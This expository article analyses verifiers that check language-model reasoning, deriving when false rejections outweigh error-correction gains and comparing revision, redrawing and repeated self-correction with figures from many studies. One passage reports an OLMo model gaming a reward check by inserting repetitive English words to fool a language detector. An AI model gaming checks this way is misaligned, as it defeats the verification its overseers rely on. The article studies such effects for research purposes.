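# Error correction gains and false rejections in verifier-guided language model reasoning

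## What does a verifier do, and what is a false rejection?

A verifier is a model or program that checks another model's work and accepts or rejects it. The model being checked, called the solver, is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that answers a question by writing out its reasoning. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) describes both as functions. The solver takes a problem and returns a solution. The verifier takes the problem and the solution and returns 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect".

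Some verifiers are short programs that compare a final answer with a known one. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean mechanically tests arguments written in a formal language. Many other verifiers are language models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes agents that work on open problems in ordinary English, where one language model writes a proof and another referees it. Such a referee can miss a mistake, and it can also make a false rejection, which means rejecting sound reasoning.

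### How one wrong step spreads

Language models do better on hard problems when they write intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so if the third line of a ten-line calculation has an addition error, the answer will be wrong even if the remaining seven lines contain no further mistakes.

Call the probability that the solver's next step is wrong, given that all earlier steps are valid, the step error rate, ε. If ε stays constant and nobody repairs anything, the chance that all T steps are valid is

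$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

When ε is 10%, ten steps are all valid 35% of the time, and twenty steps 12% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate drops below a chosen level s. The limit is roughly ln(s)/ln(1−ε). For s = 50%, that gives 7 steps when ε is 10% and 69 steps when ε is 1%.

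Sinha and colleagues offer this as intuition, but their experiment shows where it fails. They gave models a dictionary of words with integer values and asked for a running sum, so that the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text caused part of the decline, but accuracy on later turns fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models trained to think at length before answering did not show this effect.

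The formula also assumes that a solver never corrects itself, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct conclusions, shifted the answer in them by 1 or 10, and fed them back to the model as the opening of its reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 94.8% accurate with the correct opening and 28.5% accurate with the altered one. By contrast, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted faulty steps, invented facts and noise into the reasoning of nine models, which still reached the right answer in most cases, though early disruptions hurt more than late ones.

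I think the two findings are less opposed than they look.

 von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and their faulty step was a single line in an otherwise sound chain. Liao and colleagues handed the model what amounted to a finished solution with a false answer in it. Recent models also check themselves as they go: *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts about 19 such checks in the average reasoning trace. For a solver that repairs its own slips, (1−ε)^T understates the success rate. A separate verifier is there for the slips that the solver does not repair.

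### The four outcomes of a check

Take 1,000 steps, each of which follows only valid steps, and let 100 of them be wrong. A verifier that rejects 5% of the valid steps and accepts 30% of the wrong ones produces these counts:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong step | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

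- The step error rate ε is 100/1,000, or 10%. It describes the solver alone.
- The false rejection rate α is the probability that the verifier rejects a valid step: 45/900, or 5%.
- The missed-error rate δ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong step: 30/100, or 30%.
- Precision is the share of accepted steps that are valid: 855/885, or 96.6%.

α is the share of valid steps that the verifier rejects, not the share of its rejections that are mistaken. In the table, α is 5%, but 45 of the 115 rejections (39%) are false because valid steps outnumber wrong ones nine to one. If a better solver made only 20 wrong steps in 1,000, the same verifier would reject 49 valid steps and 14 wrong ones. α would still be 5%, but 78% of the rejections would be false.

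*TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the responses that a rule-based checker of math answers marked as incorrect were actually correct. Like the nearly identical 39% in the table, this is a share of rejections. α cannot be calculated from it alone, because α also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false rejection by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acting as verifier. A solution computed the area of a rectangle 4 yards by 5 yards. The verifier rejected the step because it disputed which side was the length and which the width, which doesn't affect the area. The same model also missed an error when it accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59.

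Verifiers written as programs also fail, often by treating one way of doing a task as the only way. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to agent tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request. One program, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless lookup the task allowed. It rejected all nine valid solutions in the test. Across the 19 models, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed more closely, about nine in ten false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Such a program has a missed-error rate of zero, so a low δ alone doesn't show that a verifier is good.

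Some systems also check the verifier's findings. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier for mathematical proofs and adds "meta-verification" to reduce the number of nonexistent faults it reports. OSVerify, a proof-checking system described in Liu's notes, has one agent flag possible errors and another validate them.

### One mistake, opposite names

The literature has no standard terms for the two errors. *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a solver that reasons about images with a verifier that comments after each step. It calls the rejection of a valid step a "false positive", as in a medical test, where a positive result means that the test has found something wrong. *DATUM* (2026), on spatial reasoning, follows the same convention and uses "false negatives" for wrong conclusions that pass the check.

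Lu and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so they call the rejection of a correct solution a false negative. *TinyV* does the same. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the statistical terms Type I and Type II error, and their α is an upper limit on wrong acceptances. A reader who carries α from one paper to the other reverses its meaning.

| Source | Valid work rejected | Wrong work accepted |
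|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | False positive (α) | False negative (δ) |
| Lu and colleagues | False negative | False positive |
| Kiyani and colleagues | Type II error (limit β) | Type I error (limit α) |
| Zhou and colleagues | False rejection | False acceptance |

From here on, only the plain names "false rejection" and "missed error" appear, with α and δ as in the table of counts.

### Checking a step and checking an answer

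A verifier can judge each step as it is produced or judge only the complete answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls these process verification and outcome verification. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the answer checker returns a single yes or no, while the step checker labels every step and then gives a final verdict.

Outcome verifiers are easier to train because a known final answer can serve as the label, whereas step labels require a lot of human work or an automatic substitute. But an outcome verifier checks only finished solutions, so it can't catch an early mistake before later steps build on it. It can also accept a solution that reached the right answer through a faulty step, and language models do produce such solutions.

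The error rates of step verifiers and answer verifiers can't be compared directly. If a step verifier has an α of 5% and its mistakes are independent, a solution with ten valid steps has a 40% chance of at least one false rejection (1 − 0.95^10). An answer verifier with the same α would reject that solution 5% of the time.

### What happens after a rejection

A verifier's verdict affects the result only if the system acts on it, and one way to act is to revise the work using the verifier's feedback. In the system of Sun and colleagues, the solver reads the verifier's comment before writing its next step. Rethlas, the proof-writing agent in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), works on whole proofs, and a rejected proof goes back for revision with feedback. If the verifier criticizes valid work, the solver may introduce an error while trying to correct it. Von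 Recum and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that conventional language models often changed right answers to wrong ones when asked to correct themselves without outside hints.

A system can instead discard the rejected work and try again from the same starting point. Lu and colleagues let the solver try up to ten times and kept the last attempt if the verifier had accepted none. The solver receives no criticism, so a false rejection cannot lead it to revise a sound argument, but the new attempt may be worse than the one it replaces.

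A system can choose another candidate only if it has already generated several. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings for each problem, scored them with a step verifier, and continued only the best. This matched the accuracy of continuing all 64 with up to 70% less computation. However, this method can reject a valid opening just because others scored higher.

The last option is to pass the case to a check that takes more time or compute. Kiyani and colleagues first use a verifier that takes little of either and gives a score between 0 and 1. Their system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to a stronger check, such as a human reader or a test that runs the code. Its strictness depends on where the two cut-offs are set.

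Verdicts can also be used to train the models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on examples of the output it should give. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. Sun and colleagues use SFT to train their verifier and reinforcement learning to train their solver.

When a verifier supplies the reward, a false rejection means that a correct answer goes unrewarded. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which the verifier rejected every answer in English, right or wrong. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models still improved at the task, but later than they otherwise would have.

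In the table of counts, the verifier stopped 70 wrong steps and put 45 valid ones at risk. How many valid steps can a verifier reject before the solver would have reached more right answers without it, and how does that number depend on what happens after a rejection?

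## How many false rejections can a verifier make and still raise accuracy?

A verifier raises accuracy if the solver, when revising rejected steps, repairs more than it spoils. In the table of counts, the verifier stopped 70 wrong steps and falsely rejected 45 of the 900 valid ones. If the solver repairs all 70 wrong steps but spoils every valid step that the verifier rejects, the verifier breaks even at 70 false rejections, an α of 7.8%. With 45 false rejections, the solver ends with 925 valid steps, up from 900 without the verifier.

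Sun and colleagues derive the general rule in an appendix to their paper. The algebra is short, and most of its potential problems come from the assumptions.

### The break-even inequality

The derivation treats the verifier as a filter on each step. A step can end up valid in two ways. Either the solver writes a valid step and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1−ε)(1−α), or the solver writes a wrong step, the verifier rejects it and the solver repairs it, with probability ε(1−δ). The probability of a valid step is the sum:

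$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon(1-\delta).$$

Without a verifier it is 1−ε. Subtracting 1−ε from the sum leaves ε(1−δ) − (1−ε)α, so the verifier helps only if

$$\varepsilon(1-\delta) > (1-\varepsilon)\alpha.$$

The left side is the correction gain, the accuracy that comes from catching and repairing wrong steps. The right side is the rejection loss, the accuracy that goes when the verifier rejects valid steps and the solver then spoils them. Dividing by 1−ε gives the limit on the false rejection rate:

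$$\alpha < \frac{\varepsilon(1-\delta)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With ε at 10% and δ at 30%, the limit is 0.07/0.9, or 7.8%. Small differences around it matter a good deal over ten steps:

| False rejection rate α | One step valid | All ten steps valid |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 90.0% | 34.9% |
| 0% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 45.9% |
| 7.8% | 90.0% | 34.9% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 27.9% |

A verifier with a false rejection rate (α) of 5% raises accuracy by 11 points, but one that catches the same number of errors with an α of 10% lowers it by 7.

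The inequality can also be applied without knowing α. The gain counts correct rejections and the loss counts false ones, so under these assumptions a verifier helps when more than half of its rejections are correct. The verifier in the table of counts helps because 39% of its rejections are false, but it would harm the better solver, for which 78% were false. Someone with a log of rejections could estimate whether the verifier helps by checking a sample by hand.

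The proof defines δ as the verifier's miss rate on errors that this solver actually makes, so it holds even if the two models don't fail independently. They often don't, particularly when both start from the same base model, as they do in the system of Sun and colleagues. Shared blind spots make δ larger but don't change the form of the inequality. However, a δ measured on planted errors, or on another solver's errors, may be too low.

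### A better solver lowers the limit

The limit depends on the solver as much as on the verifier:

| Step error rate ε | Limit on α if δ = 30% | Limit on α if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

At an ε of 1%, a thousand steps contain 10 errors. The verifier catches 7 of them, so it can make at most 7 false rejections among the 990 valid steps, or 0.7%, without lowering accuracy. Better detection barely raises this limit, since a verifier that caught all 10 errors could still reject only 1.0% of valid steps. For a strong solver, nearly all the room for improvement is in lowering α.

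The same rule also shows which solvers a given verifier suits. The verifier raises accuracy only while the solver's error rate per step, ε, is above α/(1−δ+α), which is 6.7% for an α of 5% and a δ of 30%. If a team keeps this verifier but upgrades its solver from 90% to 95% accuracy per step, ε falls from 10% to 5% and the verifier begins to lower accuracy.

Two other papers arrive at this condition for whole answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, considers any extra model call that takes an existing answer and may change it. Let p₀ be the accuracy before the call, c the share of wrong answers that the call makes right, and γ the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The call raises accuracy only if

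$$c > \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\gamma.$$

The multiplier p₀/(1−p₀) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Since c cannot exceed 1, a verifier call cannot raise the accuracy of a solver at 95% if the call turns more than one in 19 right answers wrong. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng obtain the same threshold for a model that repeatedly revises its own work.

Once someone has scored the answers before and after the call, Reitich's rule is arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments measure the rates of repair and loss that go into it. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems and then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, was right 83.8% of the time alone. After reading solutions by a model from the French company Mistral, it repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but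 lost 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. At that starting accuracy and rate of loss, it would have had to repair 141% of its errors to break even. When the Mistral model read Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, because it repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 of its 173 right ones.

The reversal changed the rates as well as the starting accuracy, so it doesn't isolate the multiplier. A result from Huang and colleagues, which Reitich reanalyses, comes closer. They asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 grade-school word problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. Even if it had repaired all nine errors, spoiling more than nine of the 191 right answers, or 4.7%, would have lowered the score. Huang and colleagues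 also ran a version that left answers alone if they were known to be right, which is a verifier with an α of zero, and the score rose to 195.

### False rejections over many steps

The main theorem in the paper by Sun and colleagues leaves false rejections out. Assuming that they are negligible, it gives the probability of T valid steps as (1−εδ)^T, against (1−ε)^T without the verifier. A remark in the appendix then brings α back and states the break-even inequality. Right after that, α disappears again. The paper estimates how many times likelier a fully valid solution becomes with the verifier as

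$$e^{T\varepsilon(1-\delta)},$$

and concludes that the benefit grows exponentially with length, provided that the break-even inequality holds.

The proviso gets the direction right but not the size. Dividing the step success rate with the verifier by the rate without it, and raising the result to the power T, gives the full ratio:

$$\left[1-\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon(1-\delta)}{1-\varepsilon}\right]^T.$$

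With ε at 10% and δ at 30%, the two compare as follows:

| Steps T | Published growth factor | Full ratio, α = 0 | Full ratio, α = 5% | Full ratio, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 33 | 42 | 3.9 | 0.32 |

At an α of 5%, the inequality holds comfortably, but the published factor overstates the benefit over 50 steps more than eightfold. Both the published and corrected factors are ratios of success rates that shrink as the number of steps grows. The solver alone completes 50 valid steps 0.5% of the time, and the corrected factor of 3.9 raises that to 2%.

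The limit on false rejections doesn't depend on the number of steps, T, because T appears only as an exponent. A verifier that raises accuracy on one step also raises it over fifty, and one that lowers accuracy does more harm on longer tasks.

### What if the rates vary?

The analysis so far treats ε, α and δ as constant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general form for a single run, in which each step has its own probability λₜ of being the first failure and the probability of completing the run without failure is the product of 1−λₜ over all steps. The verifier's ratio generalises in the same way, with one factor for each step. A verifier could then lower accuracy at the start of a task, where the solver is reliable, and raise it towards the end.

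Sun and colleagues consider it conservative to assume constant rates. They argue that an unaided solver's error rate tends to rise as the text gets longer and that guidance steadies it, so the formula should understate the benefit. That is plausible for ε, but their argument doesn't cover α, which could also rise as the verifier has more to read.

Their own system has a further problem. The solver's prompt contains all of its earlier steps, so a wrong step stays in view after the verifier has flagged it. Sinha and colleagues saw later accuracy fall under that condition. They also estimated from annotated agent failures that something similar accounted for roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web search and tools, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text world. They caution that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. The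 effect also seems to depend on how hard the steps are. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models that only had to add 1 to a counter at each turn stayed accurate, whereas models keeping a running sum in Sinha and colleagues' test had not.

The exponent assumes that errors are independent, and this assumption holds better than one might expect, at least in small cases. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to walk through a tree and decide when it had visited all k branches of a node. The share of fully correct decisions fell roughly as a constant to the power k, as it would if errors were independent. The share departed from this curve at 128 branches, which Phua and colleagues attribute to correlated errors.

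Variation between problems does more damage to the rule. Suppose that half of the problems are easy, with an ε of 2%, and half are hard, with an ε of 18%. The average is still 10%, and a verifier with an α of 5% and a δ of 30% still passes the test on the average. But over ten steps:

| | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| Hard problems | 13.7% | 36.9% |
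| All problems | 47.7% | 46.8% |

The verifier passes the test when the test uses average rates, yet it lowers average accuracy. It raises accuracy by 23 points on the hard problems but lowers it by 25 points on the easy ones, where the limit on α is only 1.4%. Using an ε averaged over a whole benchmark can therefore give the wrong answer, so the test should be applied separately to groups of problems of similar difficulty.

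In Reitich's data, rates estimated on two samples of arithmetic problems predicted accuracy on a third with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of difficulty stayed the same. When the target problems were all of one difficulty level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) reports results separately for hard and easy problems. Its verifier is a computer algebra program that picks equations out of the solver's text as they appear, tests numerically whether the two sides agree, and interrupts if they don't. Across 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model, from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose by 8.4 to 8.8 percentage points on problems that the solver got right in one to three of four other runs, and these problems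 supplied about 82% of the total improvement. There was little net change on problems that it had solved all four times.

By the arithmetic above, false rejections should hurt accuracy most on the problems the solver reliably gets right. Accuracy on those problems didn't fall, which suggests either that α is very low or that the solver keeps its correct answers when the verifier wrongly objects. Elimelech and colleagues don't report α, but they note that the program can reject an equation that holds only under a particular problem's assumptions.

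### What if a wrong step isn't fatal?

The formula counts a solution as a success only if every step is valid. This assumption may be nearly correct for agents on long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failure on such tasks to a single early mistake that the agent rarely notices or reverses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 agent runs with a similar result.

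This is less true for problems with one final answer, as the earlier experiments with disrupted reasoning showed. When a solver fixes its own mistakes, some of the verifier's catches don't raise accuracy, because the solver would have found those errors anyway.

How self-correction affects the limit depends on which mistakes the solver can fix. If the solver would repair half of its wrong steps unaided and also recovers from half of the steps spoiled by false rejections, the gain and the loss both halve and the limit stays at 7.8%. If it repairs the same share of wrong steps but never recovers from false rejections, only the gain halves and the limit drops to 3.9%. The second case is more worrying when the verifier's comment stays in the prompt, because the comment continues to support the mistake.

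### When a rejection does not decide the outcome

The formula's two remaining assumptions are its least realistic. It assumes that the solver fixes every error the verifier catches and ruins every valid step the verifier rejects. Real solvers sometimes fail to fix an error that the verifier catches, and they sometimes keep a valid step that it rejects.

Relaxing both is an extension of the model made here, and not a result of Sun and colleagues. Let the repair probability r be the chance that a wrong step becomes valid after a rejection, and the damage probability d the chance that a valid step becomes wrong. A step can now end up valid in three ways:

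- The solver writes a valid step and the verifier accepts it: (1−ε)(1−α).
- The solver writes a valid step, the verifier rejects it, and the step survives: (1−ε)α(1−d).
- The solver writes a wrong step, the verifier rejects it, and the solver repairs it: ε(1−δ)r.

The sum is (1−ε)(1−αd) + ε(1−δ)r, which exceeds 1−ε only if

$$\varepsilon(1-\delta)\,r > (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha\, d.$$

Setting r and d to 1 gives back the original inequality. Solved for α, the new limit is the old one multiplied by r/d.

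The verifier with an α of 10% failed the simple test, but it passes if r is 0.6 and d is 0.3. The gain is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 4.2 percentage points per step, and the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 2.7 points. Over ten steps, the solver succeeds 41.1% of the time with the verifier, compared with 34.9% alone. The limit on α rises from 7.8% to 15.6%.

Those values of r and d are only an illustration, and several measurements are much less favourable. The usual method is to tell a model that its answer is wrong whether or not it is, and count what changes. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) did this with a model that answers questions about chemical reactions. It abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and rescued about 6% of its wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tried several kinds of objection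 on a Qwen and a Llama model, with a similar imbalance. For a solver with an ε of 10% and a verifier with a δ of 30%, the limits would be:

| Response to a rejection | r | d | Limit on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption of Sun and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Illustration above | 60% | 30% | 15.6% |
| Chemistry model | 6% | 22–32% | 1.5–2.1% |
| Small Qwen model | 12.5% | 41.8% | 2.3% |
| Small Llama model | 14.0% | 43.1% | 2.5% |

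These rates come from whole answers rather than single steps, and from objections that did not point to a fault. A verifier that explains its objections might do better. Still, the rates suggest that the simple inequality is not a worst case. It assumes a pessimistic value for d and an optimistic value for r, and for these models the optimistic value has the larger effect.

Model size may explain part of the problem. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined eight models from two families and found that the ratio of answers lost to answers repaired fell steadily as models grew, reaching parity at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers had predicted that losses would outnumber repairs at every size. At parity, r/d is 1 and the limit returns to 7.8%.

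More accurate models may correct a smaller share of their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, reports a comparison in which GPT-3.5, at 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while the strongest of three models, at 94%, corrected 16.7%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers an explanation. Calculation slips, which a second look can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a DeepSeek model's. More of the DeepSeek model's errors were in how it set up the problem.

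If that pattern is general, a strong solver has fewer errors to repair, and each one is harder to repair. On the survey's figures, the weaker model could lose up to 13.8% of its right answers in a review without a net loss of accuracy, while the stronger could lose up to 1.1%. Most of that difference comes from the stronger model's higher accuracy, and its lower repair rate accounts for a factor of 1.6.

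How often a model abandons a correct answer also depends on the wording of the request and on what else is in the prompt. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which had only 20 correct cases per model, GPT-5.2 dropped four of its correct answers (20%) when asked "Are you sure?", while more compliant models dropped none. No model dropped many correct answers when the prompt criticized the structure of its reasoning. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material from another model.

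A measurement made with one kind of objection does not carry over to another. Huang and Zhang (2026, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*) replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven frontier models and compared each with a control that omitted the objection. The models' ranking under objections that asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking under objections that only challenged the answer. When there was a correct answer to find, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not separate corrections, which a verifier's r measures, from abandoned correct answers, which its d measures.

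A model under pressure may withdraw a right answer without committing to another. In the study of two small models, a plain objection made one of them switch from a right answer to a wrong one 62 times and abandon the right answer 24 more times. Both lower end-to-end accuracy, so d is too low if it leaves out the abandoned answers.

Elimelech and colleagues provide evidence on r when feedback is specific. Their program shows the solver which line is wrong and what each side equals. Among answers that were wrong in ordinary runs and contained an error the program could detect, 21–51%, depending on the model, were right in runs with the program switched on. This overstates r, since the solver was writing a new answer and would sometimes have succeeded anyway. A safer figure is the gain in accuracy among all flagged answers, which was 6.0 to 10.2 points after subtracting any damage from false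 rejections.

The extension assumes that the solver revises the rejected step. If the system instead discards the step and samples a new one, r and d take different values, which depend on the solver's error rate.

### Repeated rounds of correction

A system need not stop after one review. It can show the solver its revised answer and ask again, as many times as it likes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out where this leads. They use two rates. The confidence level CL is the probability that a right answer stays right through a round, and the critique score CS is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy after round t is then

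$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Acc}_{t-1}\,\text{CL} + (1-\text{Acc}_{t-1})\,\text{CS}.$$

Here t counts rounds of review on one answer, whereas T counted the steps in one chain. To find where the process settles, set the accuracy before and after a round equal to each other and solve:

$$\text{Acc}_\infty = \frac{\text{CS}}{1-\text{CL}+\text{CS}}.$$

Subtracting this limit from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and the limit by CL−CS. If that factor lies between 0 and 1, as Yang and colleagues find in practice, accuracy moves steadily towards the limit without crossing it. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy.

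With a CL of 0.95 and a CS of 0.30, the limit is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%. A solver that starts below it improves, and one that starts above it gets worse:

| Round | Solver starting at 80% | Solver starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The first round helps if the share of wrong answers repaired, (1−Acc₀)CS, exceeds the share of right answers lost, Acc₀(1−CL). This is equivalent to Acc₀ < CS/(1−CL+CS), which means the solver's initial accuracy is below its limit. When a verifier decides which answers the solver revises, CS is (1−δ)r and 1−CL is αd. Substituting these and Acc₀ = 1−ε gives the break-even condition again, ε(1−δ)r > (1−ε)αd.

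The test for α also implies a ceiling on accuracy, and a verifier helps only solvers that start below it. Under the original assumptions, a verifier with a δ of 30% has a ceiling of 93.3% if its α is 5% and 87.5% if its α is 10%. A solver that is right 90% of the time therefore benefits from the first verifier but not the second. If a review never damages a right answer, the ceiling is 100%, even if it rarely repairs a wrong one.

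Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight datasets that ranged from word problems to programming. They measured CL and CS in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. In a separate test, they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B at values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy on word problems fell each round towards a limit below its starting point.

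Yang and colleagues ran only some of the 64 combinations in the eight-by-eight design because of the cost, so the support is narrower than the design suggests. The models reviewed their own answers without a separate verifier, so the link to α and δ rests on the algebra, not on these experiments. The models are also well behind current ones.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that CS stays constant. Yang and colleagues show that it barely changed over successive rounds for Llama3-8B, but there is reason to expect it to fall elsewhere, because the easy errors are corrected first. Suppose half of a solver's wrong answers have a 60% chance of being corrected in each round and the other half have none. CS is 30% in the first round. If no right answers are lost, it falls to 17% in the second and 8% in the third, because the errors that can't be corrected make up a growing share of those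 that remain.

Constant correction rates do not fit the program repair results in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten attempts to fix failing programs. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. Of the programs that never recovered, between 38% and 49% were the same wrong program repeated ten times. The first attempt produced 53% of the total improvement, which is what a constant CL−CS of 0.47 would give, but constant rates would not explain the repeated wrong programs.

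*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* shows the same pattern. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept repairing errors through the third round, by which point they had fixed 68% and 61% of them. The DeepSeek model, the most accurate solver, repaired 20% of its errors in the first round and none after that. If it had kept repairing 20% of its remaining errors each round, it would have reached 49% by the third, so a forecast based on the first round would have predicted more than twice the repairs it made. Any right answers it lost in the extra rounds would still have lowered its accuracy.

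## What does a false rejection cost when the step can be drawn again?

When a system discards a rejected step and draws a new one from the same starting point, a false rejection mainly adds an extra draw. The solver's next attempt is as likely to be valid as its first. Under the simple revision rule, a verifier with an α of 10% and a δ of 30% lowers a solver's success over ten steps from 34.9% to 27.9%. If the system redraws instead, the same verifier raises the solver's success to 69.5%.

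### Accuracy becomes precision

Suppose that the system keeps drawing until the verifier accepts a step. On each draw, the verifier accepts a valid step with probability (1−ε)(1−α) or a wrong one with probability εδ. Otherwise it rejects, and the system starts again as if nothing had happened. Since rejected draws leave no trace, the chance that the accepted step is valid is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon\delta}.$$

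This is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted steps that are valid. The denominator is the chance that the verifier accepts any given draw, so the average number of draws is one divided by it. With ε at 10% and δ at 30%:

| False rejection rate α | One step valid | All ten steps valid | Draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 90.0% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0% | 96.8% | 72.0% | 1.08 |
| 10% | 96.4% | 69.5% | 1.19 |
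| 50% | 93.8% | 52.4% | 2.08 |
| 70% | 90.0% | 34.9% | 3.33 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 21.4% | 4.76 |

Precision exceeds the solver's own accuracy, 1−ε, whenever

$$1-\alpha>\delta,$$

which means that the verifier accepts valid steps more often than it accepts wrong ones. The limit on α is now 70%, nine times the 7.8% that the revision rule allowed. A verifier that rejects half of all valid steps still raises accuracy, though it doubles the number of draws.

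The step error rate ε has dropped out of the condition. The reason is easiest to see in odds. Among accepted steps, the odds of a wrong step against a valid one are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The verifier multiplies the solver's odds of error by δ/(1−α), which is one third when α is 10%. If the solver's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the same verifier still removes about two thirds of the remaining errors. If rejected steps are revised instead of redrawn, a verifier that improves a weaker solver's accuracy could reduce a better solver's accuracy.

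A very strict verifier can also be the better choice when steps can be redrawn. With a δ of 10% and an α of 50%, step accuracy is 97.8%, higher than in any row of the table, at 2.17 draws per step. If the solver instead had to revise rejected steps, and spoiled every valid one among them, the same verifier would cut step accuracy to 54%.

The rule agrees with the repair and damage probabilities of the previous section. Redrawing until the verifier accepts a step produces a valid step with probability equal to the precision, whether the rejected step was wrong or valid. So the repair probability r is the precision and the damage probability d is one minus the precision, which are 96.4% and 3.6% when α is 10%. Substituting these expressions for r and d reduces the extended inequality to 1−α > δ.

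Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the precision rule for whole answers, where a solver answers the same question until a verifier accepts. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach an equivalent result by treating verification as a way of moving the solver's distribution of answers towards the correct ones. In the notation used here, their theorem gives a gain in accuracy of

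$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha-\delta)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon\delta},$$

or 6.4 percentage points in the example with an α of 10%. The gain is negative when α and δ add up to more than 100%.

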